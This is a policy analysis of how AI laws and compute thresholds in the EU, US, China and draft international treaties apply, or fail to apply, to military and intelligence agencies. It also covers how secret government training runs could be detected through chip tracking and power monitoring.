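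The sentence about exclusive use refers to AI systems, while the compute threshold applies to models. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that picks out tanks in satellite images, and the model is the trained part inside it. A company that sells a large model to both the public and a defence ministry therefore keeps its duties for the model. A company that trained a model only for the ministry could rely on the broader sentence about member states' powers, or argue that it never put the model on the market.

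Many systems have both civil and security uses. The act's preamble deals with them in a passage available as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, and the result depends on which use came first:

- If a military system later serves a civilian, humanitarian or police purpose, even temporarily, the act applies to that use. Whoever uses the system that way must make sure it complies.
- If a supplier markets a system for both military and civilian purposes, the supplier must comply. A defence ministry can still use the system for defence without following the act.
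- If a ministry takes a civilian system and uses it for national security, that use is exempt, whether or not the ministry modifies the system.

Police work is not exempt, although the act gives the police some special treatment. The boundary between police work and national security therefore matters, but it is hard to draw. A counter-terrorism unit may use the same software to pass information to both prosecutors and an intelligence service. Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that this uncertainty may limit the exemption in practice.

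Vogiatzoglou also finds that Article 2(3) conflicts with earlier decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. The court has held that EU law doesn't apply when a state protects national security entirely by its own means, but does apply when the state makes private companies help in a field that EU law covers. In 2020, for example, it applied EU privacy law to national rules that made telecoms companies keep customers' data for security agencies. Article 2(3) exempts both the state and the companies that help it. A future judgment could narrow the exemption, and in the meantime other EU laws may still apply. If a government ordered a phone company to search its customers' records with AI, the company could be exempt from the AI Act but still subject to privacy law.

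### The 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies with training runs above 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It did not require the Pentagon to report its own training runs to Commerce.

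The order did lead to rules for civilian agencies' use of AI, but these left out "national security systems", a term in federal law for computers that handle classified information, intelligence work, weapons or the command of troops. The order called for a separate memorandum on those systems. Biden issued it on 24 October 2024, with a document setting out the detailed rules.

The memorandum's framework restricts what agencies may do with AI, whatever the size of the model. Agencies may not use AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, or to remove human control over a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, such as some kinds of surveillance, an agency must test the system, assess the risks, train its operators and keep a list of these uses.

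These rules name the agencies that other laws leave out, so they pass the first part of the four-part test for binding a state actor, but they do much worse on the other three. The lists of uses go mainly to executive branch officials, and the framework gives no outsider a right to sue. An agency's own chief AI officer can also waive the required safeguards for up to a year at a time if, for example, they would seriously hinder the agency's work.

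Three days after revoking the 2023 order in January 2025, President Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it. Neither decision revoked the memorandum. It is unclear how far the memorandum still applies, because part of it is classified and a later president can change it in secret. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also created a team that can waive requirements not set by statute, such as those in a presidential memorandum.

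In the defence act for 2026, Congress required intelligence agencies to track and evaluate how well their AI performs. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* counts this requirement among "some very limited guardrails". A performance review could reveal a system's mistakes, but it would not stop an agency from training a larger system.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any "person" who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047. According to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), it would have required safeguards and outside audits before a developer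 released a model, and prohibited releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk.

SB 53 has no general exemption for the US government, but three of its provisions protect federal work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a company doesn't have to plan for harm from a lawful US government cyberattack that uses its model. Companies can redact their published documents to protect national security. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

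The contract provision may be the most useful to an intelligence agency, because it could let the agency create its own exemption without asking the state legislature. If the agency signed a contract forbidding a developer to tell anyone about an incident on a classified network, the developer could argue that California's reporting duty no longer applied.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely follows California's law. It has the same revenue threshold for large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the earlier bills in California, New York and Michigan as a move away from liability and towards transparency. Transparency duties suit a company with customers and a public website.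 An intelligence agency has no revenue in the ordinary sense and could not publish much about its models without revealing what they can do.

### Why state laws may not reach federal agencies

Even without a written exemption, two doctrines of American law would probably protect federal agencies from these state laws.

The first concerns the word "person". American courts presume that it excludes the government unless the statute gives some sign otherwise. In 2019 the US Supreme Court applied this presumption to the Postal Service, which wanted to challenge a company's patent through a procedure open to any "person" other than the patent's owner. The court ruled six to three that a federal agency was not a person for this purpose.

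State courts apply similar rules to state laws. In 2006 California's Supreme Court decided that public school districts were not "persons" who could be sued under the state's False Claims Act. SB 1047 would have clearly excluded government agencies, because its definition of a person ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". Under SB 53, a court would have to decide whether the legislature meant to include the NSA, and nothing in the law suggests that it did.

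A state legislature could overcome this presumption by writing "including any government agency" into the definition, but the second doctrine, intergovernmental immunity, would still apply. Under this doctrine, which comes from the constitutional rule that federal law prevails over state law, a state cannot regulate federal operations directly unless Congress clearly consents. The doctrine dates to 1819, when the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank.

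Courts let states regulate federal agencies only if Congress has clearly consented. In the 1970s the Clean Air Act required federal facilities to obey state pollution rules to the same extent as any person. Kentucky concluded that army bases and a federal uranium plant needed state permits. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1976, because Congress had not said plainly enough that federal facilities had to obtain permits as well as limit their emissions. Congress amended the law the following year to require the permits. Congress could also consent to states applying their AI laws to federal agencies, but a general requirement to obey state law might not be enough.

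The government owns Livermore, but a private company, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, runs it under contract. If the company trained a model with 10^26 operations on El Capitan, it could not easily deny being a "person". Immunity would be a better defence. In a 1988 case about a federally owned uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court said that a federal facility run by a contractor has the same protection from direct state regulation as one run by the government. Ohio won the case only because Congress had clearly let states apply their workers' compensation laws at such facilities.

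An ordinary AI company that sells to the Pentagon has a weaker claim to exemption from state law. States can generally apply a neutral law to federal contractors, as long as the law does not single them out or regulate the government itself. SB 53 therefore still covers OpenAI or Google when they sell to the Pentagon, subject to the provision on conflicting contracts. So California can learn something about the models companies supply to federal agencies, but probably nothing about models the agencies train themselves.

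### The three bills in Congress

Neither doctrine would prevent Congress from covering federal agencies, because Congress can name them in a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that are now before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

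The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer proposal, the Great American AI Act. That draft ran to 269 pages, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* says the draft also called for oversight of how agencies adopt AI. But such oversight does not necessarily mean that an agency training its own model has the same duties as a company.

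LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July 2026 and that its stated purpose is oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". Independent organisations would check developers' work. According to the sponsors' summary, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the federal attorney general or participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders if a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues say it contains no binding federal safety standards.

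The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December 2026, would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The regulator could require companies to set and follow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and computing power is an obvious input.

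The sponsors present SAFE AI as regulation of industry. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise requirements for "frontier labs" and do not mention defence or intelligence uses. Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not mention such uses for any of the three bills. If the final texts place duties on a "person" or "developer" without naming federal agencies, courts will probably rule that the duties do not apply to those agencies, even if no clause exempts them.

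Whether a law reached government agencies would also depend on what triggers its duties. A rule triggered by a model's release, as in MONITOR, would not affect an NSA model that never left the agency. SAFE AI's tests before internal use would be a much better starting point because agencies do most of their work internally, but drafters would still have to extend those tests to agencies.

Enforcement would be awkward even then, because the Commerce and Defense Secretaries both answer to the president, and a fine would only move money between federal accounts. A regulator outside the president's control, or a right for others to sue, would be more effective.

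SAFE AI could also give the state more information about AI without restraining how the state uses it. To do their job properly, government evaluators would need to learn what unreleased models can do before almost anyone else outside the company. But a model's ability to find software flaws would interest the NSA as well as a safety regulator, so SAFE AI needs rules on who may receive the evaluators' findings and for what purpose.

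Military AI may end up in separate legislation. Earlier in 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models, Senator Adam Schiff was preparing a bill on the Defense Department's use of AI. The Hill reported that the bill might become part of the annual defence act. Separate legislation would let the armed services committees use their specialist knowledge to write the military rules, but it would also make it easier for Congress to pass strict rules for companies and leave out the military ones.

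### China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI have no compute threshold. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a model that the Chinese army kept for itself would be outside them, much as it would be outside the EU's duties for models. China's 2021 data security law leaves the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, to write the rules for protecting military data.

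The main instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Threshold or trigger | Position of military and intelligence agencies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, for models placed on the market | Exempt when a system's use is exclusively for defence or national security; models kept in-house are outside the model duties | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations | Reporting duty fell on companies | Revoked January 2025 |
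| US memorandum of 2024 | Type of use, with no compute threshold | Covered, but agencies can waive safeguards | Present force uncertain |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | No general exemption; the two doctrines probably exclude federal agencies | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Federal agencies probably excluded by the same doctrines | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Federal agencies probably excluded by the same doctrines | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
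| FRONTIER Act | Tiers of frontier developers | Probably excluded unless the final text names them | Before Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Probably excluded unless the final text names them | Before Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use or release of a frontier model | Probably excluded unless the final text names them | Discussion draft |
| China's generative AI rules of 2023 | Service to the public, with no compute threshold | Models kept in-house are outside the rules | In force |

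### Why governments want exemptions

The EU's reasons for its exemption are partly constitutional. Its founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, so a broader AI Act might not have survived in court. Recital 24 adds that international law is a better framework for military AI, and that security agencies have particular operational needs and national rules of their own. These points do not justify similar exemptions in national laws, because national parliaments, unlike the EU, have the power to regulate security agencies. The survey of twenty AI middle powers nevertheless found such exemptions.

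Secrecy is the most persuasive practical reason for these exemptions. A public report on an intelligence agency's model might reveal to a rival which languages the model reads or which kinds of software it can break into. Even a notice that the agency had used more than 10^26 operations would reveal roughly how large its computers are. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that AI companies should write and publish safety frameworks, and a duty to publish is especially hard to apply to secret work.

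An agency can report in secret to an inspector with a security clearance. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make testing compulsory for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department would run the programme. It would include classified tests, according to a summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Officials could test an agency's models in secret in the same way.

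American nuclear weapons plants show the risks of self-regulation. For decades the Energy Department and its predecessors ran them largely without outside safety regulators, partly because of secrecy. The plants polluted soil and groundwater so badly that the clean-up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In 1988 Congress created an independent safety board for them, with staff cleared to see secrets. The board can inspect a plant and publish recommendations, but it cannot order the department to follow them. It shows that outsiders can examine secret work, but an AI inspector with only the board's powers would not meet the test of imposing a consequence.

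Governments also say that security agencies need to act quickly. This is a weak objection to reporting large training runs, which last weeks or months, because the agency could send a notice on the first day. It is a stronger objection to compulsory approval before use, because an agency might need a new model within hours during a cyberattack, while evaluators wanted weeks. A law could let the agency go ahead and explain its decision afterwards to someone outside the executive. That would be narrower than a permanent exemption, though agencies might come to use the emergency procedure routinely.

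The argument about adversaries is that a domestic law would restrain only the country that passed it. If Congress capped the NSA's training runs, China's army could still run larger ones. This is a strong argument against a cap and the main reason to look for international limits. It is a weaker argument against a duty to test models and report accidents. A model that fails to follow its operators' instructions or leaks secrets is dangerous to the agency that owns it, so finding the fault would make the agency stronger. However, testing takes time and skilled staff, which an agency in a close race might not want to spare.

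### Contractors and dual-use models

The exemptions are harder to defend because armed forces increasingly buy general-purpose models from the same companies that serve the public. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal regulation, says that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence operations. It objects that legal protections written for traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk.

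The best known of these protections comes from a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. The pilot's family said the manufacturer had designed the escape hatch badly. The court held that a contractor can avoid liability for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that the contractor knew of but the government did not.

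A general-purpose model does not fit this test well. The Pentagon does not specify a chatbot's design as it would a hatch's, and even the company may be unable to predict what the model will do. The defence would be more useful to a company that had adapted a model to detailed military instructions. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and Congress could decide in the same bill whether contractors keep the defence.

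Technology also moves from exempt work into civilian use. Suppose a contractor trains a model solely for a European defence ministry and later offers it to police forces. Recital 24 brings the police system under the AI Act, and selling the model commercially could also trigger the Act's duties for models. But by then the contractor would have finished most of the training and made the important choices about data and design. The Commission would be examining the model for the first time, and some of the records it needed might still be secret.

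## Whether international limits on compute would cover militaries and intelligence agencies

A treaty could address the objection that a domestic law restrains only the country that passes it. The only binding international treaty on AI in general does not cover defence. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements that would cap AI training by militaries as well as companies, but no government has adopted one.

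### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires countries to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has no compute threshold.

Unlike most AI laws, which start with companies, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI starts with public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. It lets each country decide how to deal with other private actors. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, cite media reports that the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel wanted to leave other private companies out altogether.

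The Council of Europe's AI convention is aimed at governments, but Article 3 exempts most of what their armies and spy agencies do with AI. A country "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, so it can choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence agency. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The European Commission (2025) attributes this to the Council of Europe's statute, which has kept national defence out of the organisation's work since 1949.

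Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For limits on compute, this exclusion may matter more than the ones for security and defence, because training happens before a model is ready for use. Even a civilian ministry could train a model of any size, and the convention would usually apply only once the ministry made the model available. An earlier draft covered design and development, according to Babická and Giacomin.

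Critics argue that the AI convention's national security exclusion is too broad. The older European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe, still applies to AI. It lets a state limit privacy for security reasons only if the limit has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, and it could examine an agency's AI surveillance in the same way. The United States, Canada and Japan have signed the AI convention, but the court has no jurisdiction over them.

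The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Stoyanova, 2025). In mid-October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed only one, from the EU, which is not a member. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private actors through the AI Act, so a company that builds AI solely for a defence ministry keeps its exemption under the Act.

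Once in force, the convention would give no country a right to inspect another. Each party would set up its own oversight body, and the parties would meet to discuss progress.

### A draft treaty that caps states too

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until they know how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty to do this. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join.

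The text names the state directly. Each government would promise not to exceed the training limits itself, as well as to stop companies from doing so. No court would have to decide whether an army is a "person". The draft's limits are:

- Training a model with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval in advance.
- Further training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect would be illegal above 10^23 operations.

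The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. At 30 percent efficiency, El Capitan, the American nuclear weapons supercomputer, could reach the ban threshold in less than a day and the approval threshold in about 13 minutes.

To get approval, a government would have to show its training code and data to the staff of a new international technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to agree in writing, at the site, before training began, so the Pentagon would need a Chinese inspector's signature even for a model that most AI companies would consider small. Scher and colleagues expect some of the data to be classified, so the draft requires supervised access, a log of who looked at what, and protection against copying.

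The draft also covers hardware that states already own. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and place it under monitoring. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. The definition gives "every supercomputer" as an example.

The number 16 comes from the training limits. At half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A small unregistered group of chips therefore couldn't break the ban in a reasonable time.

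Military and intelligence sites would face less intrusive inspections but would not be exempt. The technical body could rely more on automated instruments there, let fewer foreigners inside and impose stricter security on those it admitted. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces may object to any monitoring, even of computers they never use for AI, but insist that somebody must still check those computers. If the technical body could not get enough assurance about a site, for example because an agency refused to answer questions, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

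### What Washington and Beijing could block

The draft is much weaker at catching its two leading members. Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if an executive council, initially the United States and China, agreed unanimously. If China suspected that an American base was hiding a training run, the United States could block the visit. Either country could also veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including an order to switch off its own chips. Britain or France would have no veto unless it joined the council, so the United States and China could together send inspectors to a British military site.

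Scher and colleagues rely on spying to fill this gap. The American and Chinese intelligence services would investigate separately, and every party would promise not to obstruct the others' satellite surveillance and similar methods. Those methods might reveal a hidden data centre, but they would not give anyone a legal right to enter it.

The council would also need consensus to rule that a country had broken the agreement. A government with credible evidence of a breach could act without such a ruling, starting with sanctions. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other parties would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. These are real penalties, but it is hard to believe that the United States or China would keep that promise if the other struck one of its military facilities. Force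 is also useless against small breaches, such as an incomplete register, which a state could commit to test how much it could get away with.

Leaving the agreement would be harder than revoking an executive order, because a country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, remove its large groups of chips from its territory or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues also mention chips that work only with ongoing approval from several countries, though their draft does not require them.

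The limits would apply to training, so agencies could still use the models they already had to search intercepted messages or find flaws in foreign software. The limits would do little to restrain mass surveillance, except that agencies' tools would improve more slowly.

The agreement might even give intelligence agencies more information. The technical body would pass everything it collected, unfiltered, to the United States and China, including registers of privately owned chips and findings from inspections of private training runs. The two countries' officials could also interview AI researchers, and the technical body could monitor where the researchers worked. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse such powers, but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That may be a good reason to have an agreement, but it does not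 explain why an intelligence agency should receive unfiltered information about private citizens.

A less ambitious step in the same document might cover military programmes sooner. In an illustrative timetable, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, but not the models themselves. The reports would describe each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations. Either side could lie, but the other's intelligence services would then have specific claims to check.

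### Proposals for one shared laboratory

Some proposals would cap compute for everyone except an international laboratory. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other such work. A national military project would violate the ban just as a company's would.

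Governments would still have a privileged project, but they would share it. A country outside the consortium would see little difference between a rival's army and a laboratory that the rival helped to run. Members would also have to decide whether their armed forces could use the laboratory's models. If so, the ban would restrain competition between members without limiting what they did to anyone else.

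ControlAI, a London campaign group, published a similar plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. It combines international compute limits with national licensing of AI developers. Under the plan, a joint laboratory called GUARD could train larger models than licensed companies could. Whether the plan would restrain a military depends partly on the licensing laws. If each country wrote its own, those laws could contain the same exemptions and legal doctrines that protect agencies today.

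MIRI's draft would hold the United States and China to the same limits on training runs as everyone else, and it would not create a laboratory with special permission to exceed them. The two countries would, however, have special powers over the agreement. The technical body could allow larger runs for work it considered safe, such as medical technology, unless either country objected. The two governments could use this provision to approve each other's military projects, though neither could do so alone.

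### The Manchester Compact

Britain's plan is much vaguer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI under Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, gives four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

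The announcement does not mention compute limits, armed forces or intelligence agencies. It mentions governments mainly as recipients of information about risks. Burnham's central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, could apply to a weapon or a spy agency's hacking system as easily as to a company's chatbot, but someone would have to write that into the text.

There is a strong technical argument for a G20 text that covers defence. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that present safety methods have "significant limitations". Those methods would work no better in a defence ministry. Diplomats may still leave defence out, because G20 members decide by consensus and several have large military AI programmes. G20 declarations are not normally binding,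 so even a text that covered defence would put political pressure on armies without giving anyone a right to inspect them.

The Prime Minister's Office promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Whether those standards count state agencies as "developers" will be an early sign of how far Britain wants the compact to reach.

### Nuclear inspections

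States have accepted limits on their own armed forces before, on very different terms. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most member countries promise never to build nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The treaty does not require the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to accept inspections.

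All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty later made voluntary safeguards agreements with the IAEA. The American agreement excludes activities with direct national security significance, and the United States can remove a facility from the list of those open to inspection. The inspections show other countries that American power companies face the same paperwork as their own, but they do not limit the American arsenal. Under a compute treaty on this model, inspectors would check the commercial data centres of the leading AI powers but not their military ones.

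Countries without nuclear weapons have a narrower exemption. Their standard agreement with the IAEA lets them withdraw material from inspection for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. The country must tell the IAEA how much material it is withdrawing, confirm that the material will not be used in a weapon, and return it to inspection when the military use ends. The IAEA has no right to secret details of the submarine. No country is known to have used the clause, but Australia, which plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines, and Brazil, which is developing one, have been discussing arrangements with the IAEA.

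The same clause would be far more dangerous in a compute treaty. The IAEA knows how much uranium a country has withdrawn, and a country that put it into a bomb could not later return it. But a government could withdraw 10,000 chips for a few days and return them all undamaged. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s would need only 1.2 days to perform 10^24 operations. The trained model would fit on a few disks, and inspectors would learn nothing about it by counting the returned chips.

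### The chemical weapons ban and the president's veto

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that a treaty can bind armed forces, including those of the most powerful countries. The same rules apply to every party. Each promises never to make or use chemical weapons, and inspectors have visited military stockpiles and watched armies destroy them. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. It probably helped that the American and Russian armies had little use for these weapons by the 1990s, whereas many generals now think that AI will decide future wars.

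A written promise did not restrain the Soviet Union in a similar field. It joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme.

Under the chemical convention, any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, and the inspected country has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues cite this procedure as the model for the one in MIRI's draft, but under their version a single council member's objection is enough to stop an inspection.

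When Congress passed the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president deny any inspection that might threaten national security. The Senate also barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Refusing an inspection would still break the treaty, because under international law a country cannot use its own laws to excuse a breach. But no American official would have to let the inspectors in. Congress could give the president the same power in a law implementing a compute treaty, even if the treaty itself contained no such exemption.

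Nobody has tested the president's power, because no country has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear that a request would prompt one against them, or that they would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The right to inspect may deter cheating even if unused, but after almost three decades without a request, it is hard to know how well the procedure would work against a major power.

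### Managed access in a data centre

Countries agreed to challenge inspections at military bases partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for managed access. The host must let inspectors in but can hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and limit chemical analysis to showing whether a banned substance is present. At a large site, inspectors may choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concern another way.

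Nuclear treaties have used similar methods. Under New START, an American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. The treaty limited the number of warheads, so inspectors did not need to know how the warheads worked.

Counting would work well for chips too. Inspectors could check serial numbers, seal cabinets and compare the site's power consumption with its declared equipment. Scher and colleagues cite figures showing that the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Inspectors could also follow new chips from the factory. From 1988 until 2001, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants and could weigh or X-ray some of the vehicles leaving, without seeing the production lines.

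Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. Nerve gas is illegal wherever an inspector finds it, but the same chip can forecast the weather, simulate a warhead or train a banned model. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets the host of an inspection log off its computers and cover their screens. In a data centre, doing so would hide the computing that the inspectors had come to check.

Limiting what the equipment can do would let inspectors check compliance without reading any data. Training a large model requires very fast connections between chips, but a finished model can often run with slower ones. An intelligence agency could use slow cables in the room where its AI searches intercepted messages, and inspectors could check the cables and network switches without seeing the messages. Scher and colleagues warn that this difference depends on the training methods of 2025, which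 is one reason their draft would also restrict research into training across slow connections.

A nuclear weapons laboratory would be a harder case, because its simulations also need fast connections. The draft suggests restricting the precision of the numbers that chips can use, since weapons simulations rely heavily on 64-bit numbers while AI training usually works with 16 bits or fewer. Locking El Capitan's processors to 64-bit work would cut their peak speed to about an eighth. But at 30 percent efficiency the machine could still perform 10^24 operations in about a week, so the lock would slow a banned training run without preventing it. Inspectors would need other evidence, which they could get by rerunning a randomly chosen piece of the declared work on a machine that both sides trusted. If that work was a warhead simulation, the laboratory would be unlikely to agree unless the machine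 reported only whether the results matched.

Delays in access could also give a government time to hide a violation. Under the chemical convention, a host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into a challenged site, although they can watch the exits before then. Traces of a chemical weapon can survive a hasty clean-up, but a data centre's staff could stop a training run, copy the model to another site over the network and erase the records within hours. MIRI's draft allows 24 hours and lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site, but those searches would not detect a model sent over the network.

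## How a secret government computing programme could be detected

A limit on a government's training runs means little unless someone outside that government can detect a breach. Large runs are hard to hide, but small ones may be almost impossible to detect.

### Chips and megawatts

The number of chips that a training run needs is

N = C / (peak speed × utilisation × time)

C is the number of operations in the run, utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, and time is in seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, which is somewhat higher than Sastry and colleagues assume, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold, needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, the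 site needs about 45 MW. A run of 10^24 operations, at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, needs about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt.

Newer chips reduce both numbers. Going by the figures that Parshall (2026) gives in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, does the work of about 2.25 H100s and draws roughly 2.3 kW with its cooling. A run of 10^26 operations would then need about 14,500 chips and 33 MW. Taking longer over the run, or lowering the threshold, makes a bigger difference:

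| Operations | Length of run | H100s | Power | B200s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | 14,500 | 33 MW |
| 10^26 | 1 year | 7,900 | 11 MW | 3,600 | 8 MW |
| 10^26 | 2 years | 4,000 | 5.5 MW | 1,800 | 4 MW |
| 10^25 | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,450 | 3.3 MW |
| 10^24 | 90 days | 320 | 0.45 MW | 145 | 0.33 MW |
| 10^24 | 1 year | 80 | 0.11 MW | 36 | 0.08 MW |

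Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. A government could keep even a training run of 10^26 operations below that level by running it more slowly, but if the run takes too long, a later one with better chips and methods will overtake it. Parshall estimates that the longest run worth starting would be about two years under a treaty like MIRI's, which would slow technical progress. At today's pace of progress, the limit is well under a year.

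### Counting chips from the factory onward

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a monitoring scheme that much of the later work followed. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of each training run for inspectors to compare with the snapshots. Inspectors would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a stock outside the system.

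Tracking chips is the part of this approach most useful against a secret programme, because inspectors can only collect snapshots from chips they know about. TSMC dominates chipmaking and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, so inspectors at a few factories could record nearly every new chip. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than data centres. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. One such cluster of H100s could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about 58 days.

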